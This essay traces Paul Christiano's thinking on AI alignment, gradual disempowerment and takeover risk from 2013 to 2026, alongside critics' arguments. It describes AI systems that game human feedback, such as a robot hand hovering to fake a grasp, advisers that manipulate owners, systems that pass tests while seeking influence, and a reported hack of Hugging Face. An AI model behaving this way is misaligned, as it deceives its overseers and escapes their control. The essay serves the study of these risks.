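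People could lose control of resources even if no machine seeks power. Firms and ministries would replace people because machines were better and cheaper, and those that refused would fall behind. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Using one institution to repair another may not help. For example, if the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

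In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson points out a gap in the economic part of this argument. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies may push their pay down to running costs, and humans could tax anything above that. Competition doesn't force owners to give anything up either, because they can let AI systems make as much money as possible without supervision and still collect the profit. As long as the machines are working for somebody, this is also a good answer to Christiano's point that unsupervised machines would outperform supervised ones.

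Davidson therefore thinks a small group of people is more likely to gain extreme power than everyone is to be disempowered. Under such a group, influence might well have crystallized, but Christiano's third claim would be false, because the future would still be shaped only by human values, even if they were the values of very few people.

Voters and politicians might also object. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a skeptic asked what would stop a politician from winning on the promise to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more generally that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that slows them down, such as organized resistance. He expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. Kulveit and colleagues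 discuss protest, but they expect AI surveillance and policing to make it much less effective. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while states and companies still need people's cooperation.

The law could help too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents inside legal entities called "A-corps", which would have human owners. An owner would have little reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own projects. One objection is that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment by letting AIs run more of the economy. The reply is that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, so the choice is how to govern it.

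Christiano thought in 2014 that regulating machines' values would require a much smaller sacrifice than stopping growth or automation. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because limits on AI often mean giving up something valuable, and the more people have to give up, the stronger their incentive to get around the limits. By 2018 Christiano had moved closer to this view. He told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure was "in some sense, the only reason there's a problem", but quickly added that even without that pressure, impatience to get richer would leave perhaps a third of the problem.

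Davidson puts most of his trust in AI assistants. Truthful assistants much smarter than people can warn them that they are about to lose control. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would certainly want to know, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI systems do what people want is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of human power.

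But people may not choose truthful assistants. Davidson himself describes a world where customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risks, while the few who want the truth fall behind. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable machines to five-year-olds dealing with their parents, who can often change what a child wants just by explaining or showing something new. Such influence could start before machines act alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes teams of people and AI assistants that outcompete people working without AI, while the teams' output drifts away from human values. The people in those teams would keep their jobs and shares, so measures of wealth or employment would not reveal the change.

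## How alignment became the decisive question for Christiano

Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues that owners can let AI systems run their businesses unsupervised and still collect the profit. That works only if the machines are trying to do what their owners want. Suppose a woman owns 1 percent of the world's machines and wants them to clean up rivers. If they have learned to produce favorable reports about rivers instead, she may get those reports while the rivers stay polluted. She still owns her share of the machines, but she has almost no influence over the rivers.

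An owner's influence is roughly the share she owns multiplied by the fraction of the machines' work that serves her wishes. Today that fraction is usually fairly high, because human managers want their salaries, fear lawsuits and more or less understand what their employer means by a clean river. Once machines do the work and make the decisions, the fraction depends on what the machines are trying to do, so alignment determines whether human owners keep their influence.

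In 2014, Christiano thought people might prevent the bad outcome through regulation, coordination among researchers "or something else", and that this would sacrifice much less than stopping growth. He did not present it as a technical problem. But limiting the values that machines pursue sacrifices little only if somebody knows how to build machines that pursue the permitted values and work about as well as the others. If a safe machine does half as much work for the same money, banning unsafe machines halves what that money can buy and gives every company and country a reason to cheat. In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that people would have to either agree to forgo the more effective AI or make enough technical progress that the trade-off disappears. Alignment research aims at that progress, which would also make an agreement much easier to reach.

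### The optimism of 2013

Eighteen months before the essay, Christiano had been more hopeful. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he asked whether a good future would come from self-interested people bargaining for pleasant lives or from altruists deliberately trying to create one. He thought the altruists were the more likely source. In his view, long-run competition favors patient people whatever their goals, rather than stripping away kindness as many people expect. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to save, expand and defend their property as someone who hopes to fill it with copies of themselves. Selfish desires mostly concern the near future, so over the centuries they should lose influence to people's long-term wishes, which he thought were largely altruistic. He guessed that a future built on everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps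 ten times worse, by his own standards, than one built on his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse.

This argument applies to any patient agent, including a machine whose only goal is to copy itself. A reader pointed out that Christiano was assuming people would succeed in giving their machines altruistic values. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He thought people would more likely than not handle it, though he wouldn't have put the chance as high as 90 percent, and he called it an important thing to work on. The reader also worried that machines with stable human values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, a problem the essay raised a year and a half later.

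In his own accounts of how he came to alignment research, Christiano doesn't credit the 2014 essay. He told 80,000 Hours that he began with a concern for future people, asked what could permanently change the course of civilization, and arrived at extinction and changes in the distribution of values. Handing decisions to AI systems with different goals seemed the most likely way for that distribution to change. He then looked at how people build AI and became convinced that the problem was real. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he traces his work on training AI with human feedback to views about alignment he already held in 2015. The essay is good evidence of what he believed in 2014, but weak evidence that writing it changed what he did next.

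### Training machines on what people want

By November 2016 Christiano was thinking about human-level AI that developers could build without any new ideas about how intelligence works, which he called "prosaic" AI. For example, they could train large neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns more reward. He gave prosaic AI at least a 10 percent chance.

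The reward has to be something a computer can calculate, which is easy for profit but not for the interests of shareholders. Christiano imagined a company made up of software trained to maximize profit. While the software is weak, its owners benefit, because they control its hardware and the law restrains it. Once it becomes much more powerful than its owners and the police, nobody has a ready way to make it serve its owners. This adds a mechanism to the PepsiCo example. In 2014 Christiano feared that people would give machines goals that were easy to specify, and in 2016 he explained that the leading training method gave them little choice.

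He also argued against waiting to see what advanced AI would look like. Suppose the most likely design has a one in five chance of being right. Researchers who work on it waste their effort four times out of five, so knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most five times as productive. He argued that this gain is too small to justify doing nothing for years. In August 2026 he reread the post and thought it described the present well, but that he had put too much weight on new methods and too little on scientific understanding.

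In 2017 Christiano and his colleagues published a way to train a system without writing a formula for the reward. People watch two short clips of the system's behavior and pick the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Developers later used this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI and, according to Filan (2021), eventually ran the language model alignment team there.

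The weakness of RLHF is that people can reward only what looks good to them. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. Christiano's example in 2018 was an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design without knowing whether it is sound, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and give up much of what AI could do for them.

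Christiano hoped people could use AI to check AI. In his proposal, called iterated amplification, a person supervises a system with the help of several copies of it, so that the supervisor stays a little smarter than the system. By the end the person does very little, and the outcome depends on whether each round of training has preserved the right goals. He never regarded human feedback as enough by itself. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems.

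### Two ways to lose influence

Christiano gave his fullest account of the danger in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two kinds of failure. One is gradual and comes from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep those that work, but Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether he ought to vote for her. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, so in Christiano's scenario police departments get better at reducing reported crime than at reducing crime. Investors own ever more valuable shares, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

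People would notice some of this and improve the measures. But as the world became too complicated to follow, they would have to automate those improvements too, which would require another measure. Christiano expected real disagreement about whether anything was wrong, since people would be getting richer for a while. In the end human values would be "just one of many forces in the world", a phrase very close to the heading he had used in 2014.

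The other kind of failure is sudden. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence for its own purposes would do so because good performance is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behavior doesn't solve this, since such a system would have reason to pass the tests. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce these systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. They might behave well for years and then stop when people could no longer recover. In 2014 he had written that none of his three changes was likely to come in discrete jumps. By 2019 he thought people could lose control in a sudden jump, even after a long, gradual decline.

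*The strategy-stealing assumption*, which Christiano posted in September 2019, is about when alignment would be enough for people to keep their influence. Suppose people control 99 percent of all resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent. People could split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and each group could copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. On average, people should then keep their 99 percent. Like his 2013 argument about patience, this one relies on money, machines and territory being useful for almost any goal. It also explains why he thought alignment mattered so much, because people can't use this defense if their machines won't faithfully copy a strategy for them.

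People could keep most of the total for a long time, though not forever, even if alignment slightly slowed the growth of their machines. If their machines grew by 9 percent a year while unaligned ones grew by 10 percent, people would still hold more than 97 percent of the total after a century, and their share would take about 500 years to fall to half. If alignment cut the growth of their machines to 5 percent, their share would fall to half in 99 years. All of this would happen sooner in a faster-growing economy.

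One commenter doubted that aligned machines could keep up, because a machine that follows its user's immediate wishes may lose to one that plans far ahead. Christiano replied that the immediate wish could be very general, such as making money and keeping the user in control of it. That answer seems right, but it doesn't help if many people never try to align their machines, which was another of the commenter's worries, or if a conflict ruins the air and farmland that people need and machines don't.

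### Christiano's warnings in 2026

In 2019, Bergal interviewed Christiano as someone relatively hopeful that the arrival of advanced AI would go well (*Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*).

In August 2026 he returned as executive director to the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. In November he gave the AI Safety Foundation's 2026 *Hinton Lectures*, three public evenings in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The estimates he gave in these months are easy to confuse because they concern different events under different conditions.

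| Date in 2026 | What might happen | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% | None |
| September 9 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | None; all things considered |
| November 9 | AI takeover within three years | "something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible |
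| November 16 | AI takeover within one year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None |
| November 16 | AI takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed without precautions |

Christiano used "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He thought an AI system could also take over if the methods kept working, because developers might apply them badly.

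The one-year figure may have risen less between September and November than it seems. Four percent is four times 1 percent, while 10 percent is only two and a half times 4 percent, so his September estimate was already closer in ratio to 10 percent than to 1 percent. His three-year figure probably did rise. If the risk is 50 percent at full speed and zero otherwise, an overall risk of 15 percent implies only a 30 percent chance of full speed. But Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told the Toronto audience the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments slowed AI down.

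His main reason for alarm is the sudden failure he described in 2019. Developers can penalize a system for bad behavior, but it may learn only to avoid the penalty, which gives it a reason to stop people from noticing what it does. Gibbs (2026) recounts in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that his opening lecture covered an incident earlier in the year in which OpenAI's AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano had written in August that no conceptually surprising change is needed to get from a model that does this for reward to one that would try to take over a government.

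At the Alignment Research Center, Christiano is trying to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, so that researchers can predict its behavior in new situations and train it accordingly. He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Although he considers the work an exceptional opportunity, he expects it to reduce the risk over the next few years by only a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

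Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that Christiano might have outlined nearly the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's central concern goes back further. According to Wells, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", as humans do today, and nobody can stop them. He said this would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if people survived, the same loss of direction he had feared in 2014.

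The essay described a future that Christiano would be "sad to see", but it did not warn that people might die. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He also changed his estimate of when the danger might come, from some time in his life to possibly the next six to twelve months.

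Christiano's recommendations have also changed. In 2014 he looked forward to a radical speedup in technology and thought that only the values of machines needed regulating. He now wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, because otherwise a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to someone who didn't. Such a pause is much closer to the costly slowdown that he once considered very unlikely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano expects better security to take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

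### Is alignment the right thing to work on?

Some researchers have always thought Christiano too hopeful about alignment. In 2016 he noted that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He answered that nobody had a rigorous argument for this, since a proof would have to rule out every method anyone might think of. He added that if they were right, the world urgently needed to know, because it would have to rely entirely on coordination.

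A commenter objected more concretely to his August 2026 estimate, arguing that none of the alignment techniques companies use has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. The commenter said that most of the work consists of adding training exercises vaguely related to good behavior, and that recent security incidents seemed to occur at similar rates across models whose developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano counted such exercises among the existing methods and gave them better odds. By November his view seemed closer to the commenter's. In Patel's summary of their conversation, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This doesn't contradict his August estimate of 20 to 30 percent, since several approaches together might do better than any one alone, but it makes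 that estimate look rather low.

Other critics accept that AI will matter enormously but doubt that this implies working on alignment. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding argues that many other practical positions are reasonable on the same premise. In a future dominated by AI, software could rule, or people could stay in power while gradually upgrading their own brains. Someone who expects people to stay in power might work on political institutions instead.

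Christiano conceded part of this in 2018, when he told 80,000 Hours that how people behave, including how much they invest in safety and whether they can reach agreements, was a larger source of uncertainty than any technical research done in advance. He favored research because it was easy to increase. Ten percent more of it would be incredibly cheap, while a comparable change in behavior would be "a kind of epic project". That was a sensible case for research when the field was tiny and powerful AI seemed far away. It is weaker if the dangerous period could start within a year, because research takes time to produce results, while decisions by a few companies and governments could matter immediately. Christiano now divides his time between research, advice to governments and oversight of OpenAI. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion, but Patel reports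 that both want a real plan for one, and that if this requires a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

Christiano's weakest answer is to the objection that aligned AI could concentrate power in its owners' hands. If a small group tried to seize power, as Davidson fears, human soldiers and officials might refuse to help, but perfectly aligned machines would obey.

In 2013 Christiano could be fairly relaxed about whose values won, because he expected people's long-term wishes to be similar once they had thought about them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to doubt this. People with very different views agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not survive once people have plenty of them and must decide what to use them for. Patience doesn't guarantee kindness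 either, since someone who wants a monument to their own family to stand for a million years can be as patient as a philanthropist.

The strategy-stealing argument has the same limitation. It explains how people with aligned machines could keep their initial shares of influence, however unequal. If one company owned half the world's machines when researchers solved alignment, the argument suggests it would keep controlling half.
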